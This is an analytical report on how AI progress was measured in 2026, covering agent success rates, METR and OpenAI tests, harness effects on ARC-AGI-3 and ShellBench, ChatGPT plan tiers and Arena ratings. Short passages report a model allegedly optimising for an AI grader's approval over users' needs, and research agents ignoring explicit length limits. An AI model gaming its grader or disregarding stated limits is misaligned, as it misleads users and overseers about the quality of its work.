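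Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on how hard it is to check an agent's work. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task, checks the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent has failed. At a success rate of 46%, the agent saves her an average of 1 hour 23 minutes, minus checking time. If checking takes half an hour, she comes out almost an hour ahead. If it takes two hours, she would have been faster doing the work herself. At March's success rate of 23%, she would have lost time whenever checking took more than 41 minutes.

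An unreliable agent can be very useful to someone who recognises bad results quickly. People who can't do that need much higher reliability before delegating is worthwhile, so the slow growth of the 80% horizon would disappoint them.

When a program can check the work, the agent can also keep trying. An agent with an independent 35% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts 88% of the time, and the program would identify the good result. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the benefit is smaller in practice. Without a way to check the results, the user may just have five answers to choose from.

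Ease of checking helps explain why METR's findings can sound much more impressive than OpenAI's. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), when progress is easy to verify, agents can complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding an existing program, finding security weaknesses and making code run faster. The agents did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgement or had to anticipate an adversary.

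### Tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that require judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results are some of the most direct evidence that judgement lags behind coding, but they don't show whether the gap is growing. Models that produce no useful designs now may still produce better designs than they did a year ago. The first result is also hard to interpret without a human comparison, since experienced researchers presumably reject many of each other's ideas for evaluations too. The philosophical task has a human comparison but is further from most people's work.

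The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which he co-wrote for AI as Normal Technology, describes a longer test of the same weakness. The researchers asked the people who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. The researchers then gave AI agents the questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them yet.

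The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The research team then spent over a hundred hours studying the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

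With only two papers, the test can't establish how often agents would fail. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. But some of the failures had little to do with the reviewers' taste. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent and hours left, and both ignored explicit length limits for the paper. A better harness might prevent those mistakes, but it would be harder to stop an agent from abandoning a good idea too soon.

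Agents can struggle with open-ended work even when a program can score it perfectly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Only training time counts, and volunteers have cut it from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR compared what people and AI agents would have to spend to achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value up to a budget that METR calls the expenditure horizon, and people are better value above it.

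METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% reduction in training time. It then had six models try to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At the estimated rate, people spending $10,000 would have improved on it by about 4%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300.

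The estimate of the human cost is very uncertain and may be too low for this comparison, because the agents started after contestants had found most of the easy improvements. The next 1% might cost people more than $2,500 as well. Still, the newer models did better than the older ones, which suggests agents are improving at open-ended work when the score is clear.

In the contest, it is easy to check whether an idea has made training faster but hard to know which idea to try. Two of the most active contestants told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. OpenAI's researchers also say that agents lack what they call research taste.

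There are slight signs that AI has begun to contribute to research ideas at OpenAI. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few people's recollections, and it is often hard to tell who had an idea in a conversation.

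Progress on measurable tasks might make a model worse at other things. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He says it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. His evidence is mostly users' impressions, so it can't show that training caused the problem. But if he is right, OpenAI's own success rates may be too high for models like this, because the company used AI to judge which tasks had succeeded.

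### Slow adoption or weak capability

Most organisations make little use of agents, which could be because adoption is slow or because agents fail at the work. OpenAI helps to separate the two explanations. Slow adoption can't be much of an obstacle there, since its researchers know the technology unusually well and can use models before the public can. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. For each researcher, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work every day, about 11 times as much as in May. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. The agents still failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks when they had no help.

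This is good evidence that the agents are weak at those tasks, but they may still be useful. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. These sacrifices were hypothetical, and OpenAI's staff may be biased towards their own product. But the answers make sense if the researchers can usually spot a failure quickly.

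Most offices are less favourable places for agents than OpenAI. Employees may not be able to tell a good result from a convincing bad one, and agents may lack access to the information they need. But much office work is easier than research on frontier models. OpenAI's success rates therefore can't be applied directly to an accounting firm or a hospital, where agents might do better or worse.

Even if agents succeed at the tasks people delegate, the work as a whole may not speed up much. If agents did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish only twice as fast, or five times as fast if agents did 80% of it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks as automation advances.

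OpenAI's measures of activity are consistent with some speedup but don't show how large it is. In August, researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. Fewer people were asking other teams for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. High-level planning still accounted for only a tiny share of the text that agents produced. Agents may be taking over the routine parts of research much faster than the decisions about what to research. If so, extra experiments will help only as far as people can choose good ones and interpret the results.

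## How much of a test score belongs to the software around the model

OpenAI's success rates and METR's time horizons both come from models running inside a harness, so either figure can rise because the model or the harness improved. The harness can have a large effect. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, reported that it scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same test (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

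### What a harness does during a test

The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so 62.7% doesn't mean Astra finished 62.7% of the games. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public ones.

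That post and ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describe how ARC Prize's own harness, which it now calls the Standard harness, runs a game:

1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the current state of the game as text, and a record of earlier moves.
2. The model reasons privately, then replies with one action, such as a button press or a click at a pair of coordinates. It can add notes to the reply.
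3. If the model answers in the structured format but gets the format wrong, the harness asks again. Otherwise it passes the action to the game and collects the result.
4. The harness discards the private reasoning and keeps the visible reply, so the model remembers only what it wrote down.
5. When the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.
6. The loop repeats until the game ends or the run reaches a limit, such as a maximum cost.

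The model has no other tools by default, so it can't run code or search the web.

*Work Agents* (2026) uses "agent harness" for software that manages memory, tools and the loop of actions, and "evaluation harness" for software that sets up the task and checks the result. ARC Prize's program does both jobs. The comparisons here are between agent harnesses, with the same tasks and scoring.

### Changing one thing at a time

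As with models and interfaces, separating the effects means getting a score for all four combinations, here of an older model A and a newer model B with harnesses 1 and 2. B1 − A1 is what the newer model adds in harness 1, and A2 − A1 is what harness 2 adds to the older model. The interaction is how much more harness 2 adds to the newer model than to the older one:

interaction = (B2 − B1) − (A2 − A1)

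If the interaction between model and harness is zero, the gains from improving each one add up. If it is large, how much a harness adds to the score depends heavily on the model, and changing the harness may reverse the ranking of two models.

ARC Prize's scores for Astra hold the model fixed and change the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
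|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter harness carries over the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, it also uses compaction, which replaces old material with a summary. Neither feature is specific to these games. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

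The 37-point gap compares Astra's best scores in each harness, which came at different effort settings. At equal settings, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, so on this test better memory raised the score more than extra reasoning about each move. ARC Prize changed both memory features together, so its scores don't show which mattered more. The scores also come from single runs, according to ARC Prize's testing policy, so chance may explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

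With the Standard harness held fixed, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, so changing the model to Astra added 55 points, about one and a half times the gain from the adapter. The previous record, however, belonged to Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra beat it by 32.5 points, slightly less than the adapter added.

This comparison is fair only if the earlier models ran in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol did, and ARC Prize began reporting the alternative only with Astra. But three details could still affect the comparison.

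ARC Prize changed the standing instructions in June because it had noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only the action, leaving themselves no notes. The instructions now state explicitly that the model's notes will carry forward. ARC Prize didn't retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were tested after the change, so their scores are comparable with Astra's in this respect. The scores in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, 0.43% and 0.18%, predate the change.

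ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, but Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098. If earlier models had to stop at the limit, some of Astra's lead may come from its bigger budget. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize connected to OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, through an older programming interface that lacked some features. If it did, the model may have scored lower than it could have.

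In OpenAI's July post, keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 25 points, with a sixth of the output tokens. Nearly the same change raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort, so the interaction is about 11 points in the newer model's favour. The difference is much larger as a share of the points each model had left to gain, at 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96% for Astra. Both comparisons are rough, because OpenAI used the public games and its own version of the harness, while ARC Prize tested Astra on games it keeps private.

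### Why ARC Prize compares models on the lower score

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because it gives every model the same minimal harness. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI nevertheless cited 99.9% on its launch page as evidence that Astra had saturated the test. TNW says that many outlets, including itself, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and so credited the new model with an extra 37 points that came from the harness.

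ARC Prize has another reason to exclude harnesses built for a particular test. The Decoder describes a trial with Duke University in which a hand-made harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew. The model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. The builders had worked out how to play the first game, so the high score reflected their intelligence as well as the model's.

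Later harnesses have raised scores further. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, almost 70 points above the model's official score. This is the company's own claim, and it's probably about the public games, because outsiders can't normally get the others. If it holds up, the harness raised Opus 5's score by more than switching from Opus 5 to Astra did, and we couldn't tell from a score near 100% whether it came from Astra or from an older model with better software.

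OpenAI objects that the Standard harness doesn't let its models keep their private reasoning through a long task. The company trains them to keep it, and both ChatGPT and Codex work that way. A person would also do badly at a puzzle if they forgot every thought they hadn't written down, especially if nobody had taught them to take notes.

This is a fair criticism, because identical treatment can hurt some models more than others. For example, under the instructions ARC Prize used until it changed them in June, GPT and Gemini models lost their notes while other models wrote out their reasoning. But if each developer chooses its own harness, a rival can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from more work on the software.

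The Standard harness also measures the real skill of keeping useful notes. Astra recorded its position, the rules it had worked out and its unfinished plans in a compact notation it invented during the games. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise. Part of Astra's lead in this harness may therefore come from notes that replaced some of the memory the harness threw away.

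### ShellBench: twelve models in five harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusual test, and results from two OpenAI models can't show how harnesses affect models in general. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison on everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant or rearranging an appointment. Its tasks are based on more than 10 million requests to AI assistants, and the workspaces contain a median of 188 files, some of them irrelevant or out of date.

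Twelve models each attempted 100 tasks three times at each of three effort levels. They did this in five harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenClaw, Pi and Hermes, which come from other groups. One model didn't run in Hermes, so there were 53,100 attempts. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed for five of the models.

| Model | Average | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw | Pi |
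|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 55.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4 | 53.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 47.4 | 38.1 | 49.4 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 56.0 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 (Meta) | 39.7 | 42.4 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 41.1 |
| Mean of the 11 models that ran in every harness | 44.7 | 42.9 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 45.2 |

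Koc and colleagues found that, among the 11 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in these scores and the choice of harness for 0.4%. The other 4% combines chance with the effects of particular pairings of model and harness. The researchers conclude that the model matters more than the harness.

The conclusion depends heavily on which models are compared, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Their weakest model passed only 18.8% of attempts, so the differences between models were bound to be large. When they kept only the five best models, the model's share fell to 65.6% and the harness's rose to 16.5%. The same calculation on the top three rows of the table gives about 2% for the model, 55% for the harness, and 43% for interaction and chance. Changing the model is therefore the better first step for someone using a weak one, but someone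 already choosing among the leaders has more to gain from avoiding a bad combination of model and harness.

The ranking of Astra and Fable 5.2 depended on the harness. Astra led by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed by 7.6 in Claude Code. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, because repeating a set of attempts typically changed a score by about two points. The models also didn't simply do best in their makers' harnesses. Fable scored highest in Hermes, and Astra did no better in Codex than in Hermes.

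The three OpenAI models made well over twice as many tool calls in Claude Code as they did on average, which suggests that they had trouble with its tools. But each harness has its own instructions, tools and software, and the experiment can't show which of these caused the trouble.

Muse Wonder Full's score varied the most, from 56% in Pi to 38.1% in Claude Code. In almost 19% of its Claude Code runs, it failed every criterion, which the researchers take to mean that it left no files. Without those runs, its pass rate there would be about 47%, so they account for roughly half of the gap. These failures look more like a fault in how the model and Claude Code worked together than a limit on what the model can do. Muse Wonder 1.0, also from Meta, had its best score in Claude Code.

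The ranking of the harnesses is much less reliable than the main result. OpenClaw, Pi, Hermes and Codex finished within 0.2 points of each other. On many tasks the assistant also had to name the files it had used, and an attempt failed if it missed any requirement. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right place, but 331 of those failed only because they didn't name the sources properly. When Koc and colleagues dropped the requirements about sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth to first.

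Several of the researchers help maintain OpenClaw, the harness that came first by a hundredth of a point, but they also found that harnesses barely differ on average, which does little to promote OpenClaw. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own attempts. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of the individual requirements they checked, but nobody checked its verdicts on whole tasks.

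### Plain harnesses and commercial ones

In February, METR (2026) tested whether its general-purpose harnesses hold models back in programming, where companies have put the most work into harnesses. If they did, METR's time horizons would understate what people can get from the same models. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither commercial harness gave a longer time horizon than its usual ones. Earlier tests with a few other models had pointed the same way.

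This result is reassuring about METR's chart, at least for 2025 models. If commercial harnesses had greatly outperformed METR's, a change of harness could have looked like progress in the models. But the result may not hold for later models, which developers have trained more specifically to work with their own products.

Results from Terminal-Bench, where agents do technical work by typing commands, are more mixed. Two models on its leaderboard ran in both their maker's harness and Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness, which is deliberately simple so that it won't favour any developer's models. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, while Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. The commercial harnesses added about 5 and 3 points. GPT-5.5 led by 0.3 points when each model ran in its own company's harness, but Fable 5 led by 2.2 points when both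 ran in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of around 2 points.

The spread can be much wider. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that, on an older version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in a research system called Meta-Harness. Within the same harness, switching to a newer generation of model often improved the score by more than 10%, so neither the model nor the harness explains the results alone. The paper compares only the pairings of model and harness that appear on the leaderboard, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment like ShellBench.

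It is still consistent with METR's result, because METR compared its harness with Claude Code and Codex, not with the best harness possible. Commercial coding agents also have to be pleasant to use, ask permission before risky steps and handle many kinds of project, none of which necessarily raises a benchmark score.

### Whether a harness counts as capability

People disagree about what these results mean partly because they are asking different questions. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings that customers get. A model's score in a harness that discards its reasoning is not useful to someone who works with a product that keeps it. By this standard, 99.9% is a more useful measure of Astra's skill at these games for a ChatGPT user than 62.7% is.

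TNW objects that OpenAI sells a model, but the 99.9% was scored by the model and the software around it together. The objection matters to developers who connect Astra to a harness without those memory features. It matters less to people who use ChatGPT or Codex, and TNW notes that any developer can turn the features on.

A buyer should test the exact combination of model and software they plan to use, and look at the cost as well as the score. On ShellBench, Astra cost an estimated $0.60 per attempt in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, where it also scored slightly lower.

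The argument for leaving the harness out is that its gains may not repeat. Once a harness keeps all of a model's reasoning, the developer can't get the same improvement again. Suppose that better models add 10 points a year to a score, and that in the second year a better harness adds another 20. A score that starts at 20% would rise to 30%, 60% and then 70%. Someone who didn't know about the harness would see the yearly gain triple and then fall back, and might conclude that AI progress had sped up and then hit a wall, although the models had improved at the same rate each year.

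However, harness gains can sometimes continue. Developers may find other improvements after memory, much as they found reasoning when pretraining stalled. Better models can also gain more from the same harness, and Astra seems to have gained more than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

The boundary between the model and the software around it also shifts, because a model can write some of that software itself. People had to build the special harness for Opus 4.6, but Astra could build much of its own. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code but didn't supply tools for each game. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would go.

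Keeping the harness fixed and simple makes the most sense for judging whether models are still improving. WildClawBench ranks models this way, using OpenClaw, and separately runs the same tasks in four harnesses. The fixed harness needs an occasional check against newer ones, because models trained to work differently could score badly in it, which would look like a slowdown. ARC Prize publishes both kinds of score, which makes that check possible.

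To show that models have reached a ceiling, someone has to test them in a good harness, because until then a low score is weak evidence of what a model can't do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% could have been taken as evidence that language models can't learn unfamiliar games, but on the public games its score nearly tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise old material.

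## What users can see of the best models

Most people judge AI progress by the assistant they use on their phone or at work rather than by running benchmarks. Their opinion can change because the model improved, they switched price plans, or the replies started arriving at a different speed. Using these impressions as evidence requires knowing which model people were using and what else changed at the same time.

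### The launch of GPT-5

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users could pick a model from a menu with names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high. The names gave newcomers little indication that o3 was better at hard problems than GPT-4.5. OpenAI then replaced the menu with GPT-5, and Willison (2025) recorded that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as GPT-5 arrived. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, a router now assigned each prompt to one of four versions of GPT-5, with an optional thinking mode for heavier work.

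A router has to estimate how hard a question is before any model answers it. It might, for example, score each request from 0 to 1 and send everything above 0.7 to the thinking mode. An accountant's question about why two totals disagree looks easy and might score 0.4. If the company running the router lowered the threshold to 0.3, the accountant would get a better answer from the same models, and the company would pay for more computing.

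On launch day, part of the router broke. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), Sam Altman wrote in a post that the failure lasted for a chunk of the day and that "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". In the same post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised to show people which model was answering and to adjust the boundary between the modes so that they got the right model more often. The second promise suggests that the router had been picking too weak a model for some questions even when it worked.

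Two days later Altman revealed how few people had been using OpenAI's reasoning models. Since the launch, the share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan who did so had risen from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) argued that these numbers explained the muted reception, because most people weren't getting the best out of AI. That is probably part of the explanation. GPT-5 was only a little better than o3, so regular users of o3 would have noticed little change. A free user who knew only GPT-4o could have noticed a much larger change, but on a typical day after the launch 93% of free users still got no reasoning.

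Altman's figures are daily shares, so they don't show how many people had ever tried a reasoning model. If every Plus subscriber had used one on a single day each fortnight, the daily share would have been about 7%. The figures are better evidence that defaults strongly affect what people use, since the share of free users getting reasoning rose at least sevenfold within days, presumably because software had started choosing it for them.

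The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to save money by sending expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI had that incentive, and it initially cut the number of reasoning requests that paying customers could make. But the share of people getting reasoning rose, which counts against the suspicion. Heavy users, who are more likely to write about AI, probably lost access while occasional users gained it. After the complaints, OpenAI let people choose a mode themselves and raised the limit to 3,000 thinking messages a week.

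### What each price plan gets

In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their prompts went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the cheapest model in the series, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* connects the change to most users' unwillingness to wait for the strongest models, which are slow. It argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better.

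ChatGPT's free and paid plans moved further apart in 2026. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) explained that free users couldn't use Sol, the flagship, when OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced unlimited free text chats with Luna, the smallest model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe each plan's access to GPT-6 in October, and RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2* describes access in late November.

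| 2026 | Free plan, ordinary chat | Plus plan, ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| Late November | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2, built on GPT-6.2 Sol |

Even the Plus column leaves out OpenAI's strongest public model, GPT-6 Astra, which was available in ordinary chat only through the Pro reasoning option. OpenAI's Pro plans start at $100 a month, and the top one, introduced in September, costs $500.

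The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* complained that free users no longer had access to frontier reasoning, and that many didn't realise this because they assumed "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". Luna, the free plan's model, has a "Think" button, but it only makes Luna reason for longer. OpenAI objected that free users had gained because Luna was better than the model it replaced. Both are right, because the free plan improved but remained well behind the paid ones.

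How much a free user misses depends on the question. In OpenAI's tests on finance, medicine and law prompts, Luna gave about 62% fewer answers containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol gave about 68% fewer. If the older model had made errors in 10 answers out of 100, Luna would have made them in about 4 and Sol in about 3. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified these results, but they suggest that someone who mostly asks factual questions could use either Luna or Sol for weeks without noticing much difference.

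If free users always got what the frontier had nine months earlier, they would see the same rate of improvement as everyone else, only later. Progress would look slower to them while that lag grew, as it did when OpenAI removed automatic switching. A lag can also make progress look uneven. In late November, paying users got a model that, in OpenAI's own tests, met every requirement of especially complex instructions 78.1% of the time, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. Free users got nothing new that week and will presumably see several months of improvement at once when they get a new model.

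When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chat on 7 October, it also changed the interface so that ChatGPT could mix diagrams, calculators and other interactive elements into its answers.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A blind comparison removes some of these problems. Arena is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote. A program then finds the set of ratings that best accounts for the whole record of votes, on the assumption that the chance of model A beating model B is:

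P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. As with the ECI, only the differences between ratings are meaningful. The formula comes from chess, and large differences seem less impressive once it is applied. The table applies it to Arena ratings that Stanford HAI collected in March 2026.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
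|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and xAI, March 2026 | 8 | 51% |
| First and fourth companies, March 2026 | 22 | 53% |
| First and fourth companies, a year earlier | 97 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and the leading model of early 2023 | 181 | 74% |
| OpenAI and Google, early 2023 | 205 | 76% |

Someone comparing the leading models of the top four companies in March 2026 would barely have been able to rank them. The gap between companies can shrink while all of them improve, and Stanford HAI's figures show that this was happening, so the similarity between their models doesn't mean that AI had stopped improving.

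The best Arena rating was 1,322 in early 2023, 1,405 in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026. It rose by about 45 points a year over the first two years and about 90 points a year after that, so the pace of improvement roughly doubled, much as it did on Epoch AI's index.

Three scores are weak evidence of a trend, and the voters and their questions have changed since 2023. Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more headings, lists and bold type. To account for this, Arena has an option called style control, which estimates how much these features help and subtracts their effect. Stanford HAI used the adjusted ratings. The adjustment may remove some real quality, because some answers need to be longer. Voters may also have different taste in formatting from regular users. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for chat, it advertised less unnecessary detail and less formatting.

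*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, describes a more serious problem. Companies could privately test several versions of a model on Arena and publish the result of only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, and each rating had a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high by luck alone, which is nearly the whole gap between the top four companies.

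New votes after release would correct for luck, but the company would still have picked the version whose style voters liked best. Singh and colleagues also found that some companies got far more data from Arena than others, and that training on that data improved results on tests derived from Arena. Part of the faster rise since 2025 may therefore come from companies learning what Arena's voters like. The ratings show no sign of a slowdown, but they are weak evidence that progress has sped up.

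### Why votes can level off while ability rises

Votes could still level off, because most people ask fairly easy questions. Suppose 90% of prompts are easy and 10% are hard. Suppose also that voters choose the model that answers correctly if only one of the two does, and pick at random otherwise. The newer model's share of the votes is then 50% plus half the difference between the two models' overall success rates. The next table shows four hypothetical generations of a model.

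| Generation | Success on easy prompts | Success on hard prompts | Votes won against the previous generation | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | | |
| 2 | 90% | 5% | 64% | 98 |
| 3 | 98% | 30% | 55% | 34 |
| 4 | 99% | 80% | 53% | 21 |

Each generation gains less in rating than the one before but more on hard prompts, where the gains are 4, 25 and then 50 percentage points. A scientist or an engineer would therefore see the most improvement in the last generation, although a typical voter would see the least.

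The example also assumes that voters recognise a correct answer. Few can check a long proof or a legal argument in the time they take to vote. If voters picked at random on all the hard prompts, the fourth generation would gain only 3 points.

OpenAI's own preference tests are consistent with this. In 2023, people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on only about 70% of prompts, although hardly anyone thought the improvement was small. Two years later, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% of everyday queries and 63% of professional ones.

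Arena's real ratings have not levelled off in this way. Voters may have started asking harder questions as the models improved, or the newer models may have kept getting better at things that matter even when the question is easy, such as tone and judging how much to say. If the ratings do flatten, that alone won't show that the models have stopped improving. To find out, one would have to look separately at votes on hard prompts, preferably from people who can check the answers.

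### What waiting does to an impression

People's opinion of a system can also change while its answers stay the same. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people an assistant running GPT-4o and randomly set it to pause for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. Some participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others did advice tasks, such as comparing a promotion with a new job.

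People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the replies as more thoughtful, at about 6.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.8 among those who waited 2 seconds. Replies after 9 seconds also seemed a little more useful than replies after 2. The length of the wait had no clear effect on ratings for clarity or trust, or on how many prompts people wrote. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

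The result for thoughtfulness is more reliable than the one for usefulness. The researchers tested seven ratings, and one result as strong as the one for usefulness could fairly easily turn up by chance. GPT-4o also wrote new replies for each participant, though random assignment should have kept the average quality about the same across groups. The researchers excluded a further 63 people because their replies typically came later than planned. An extra half-second was enough to exclude someone from the 2-second group but not from the other two, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't intend.

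Tan and colleagues describe an earlier study of image generators in which participants sometimes gave higher ratings after a longer wait even when the images were identical, so differences in output could not explain the higher ratings. Web searchers, by contrast, prefer pages that load faster even when the content is the same. Tan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which showing a message such as "Analyzing your request..." during the wait increased people's trust.

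People also dislike waiting in spoken conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) had people talk to virtual characters that replied at three different speeds. Most said they would use the fastest system, and they rejected the slowest.

These results are compatible if people compare the wait with what they expect from a capable person. A pause before a written answer may suggest careful thought, while the same pause in conversation is awkward. If so, the quick replies of GPT-4o's voice mode and the slow replies of the first reasoning models could both have made those systems seem smarter than their answers justified. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it is still thinking, which may slightly weaken this effect.

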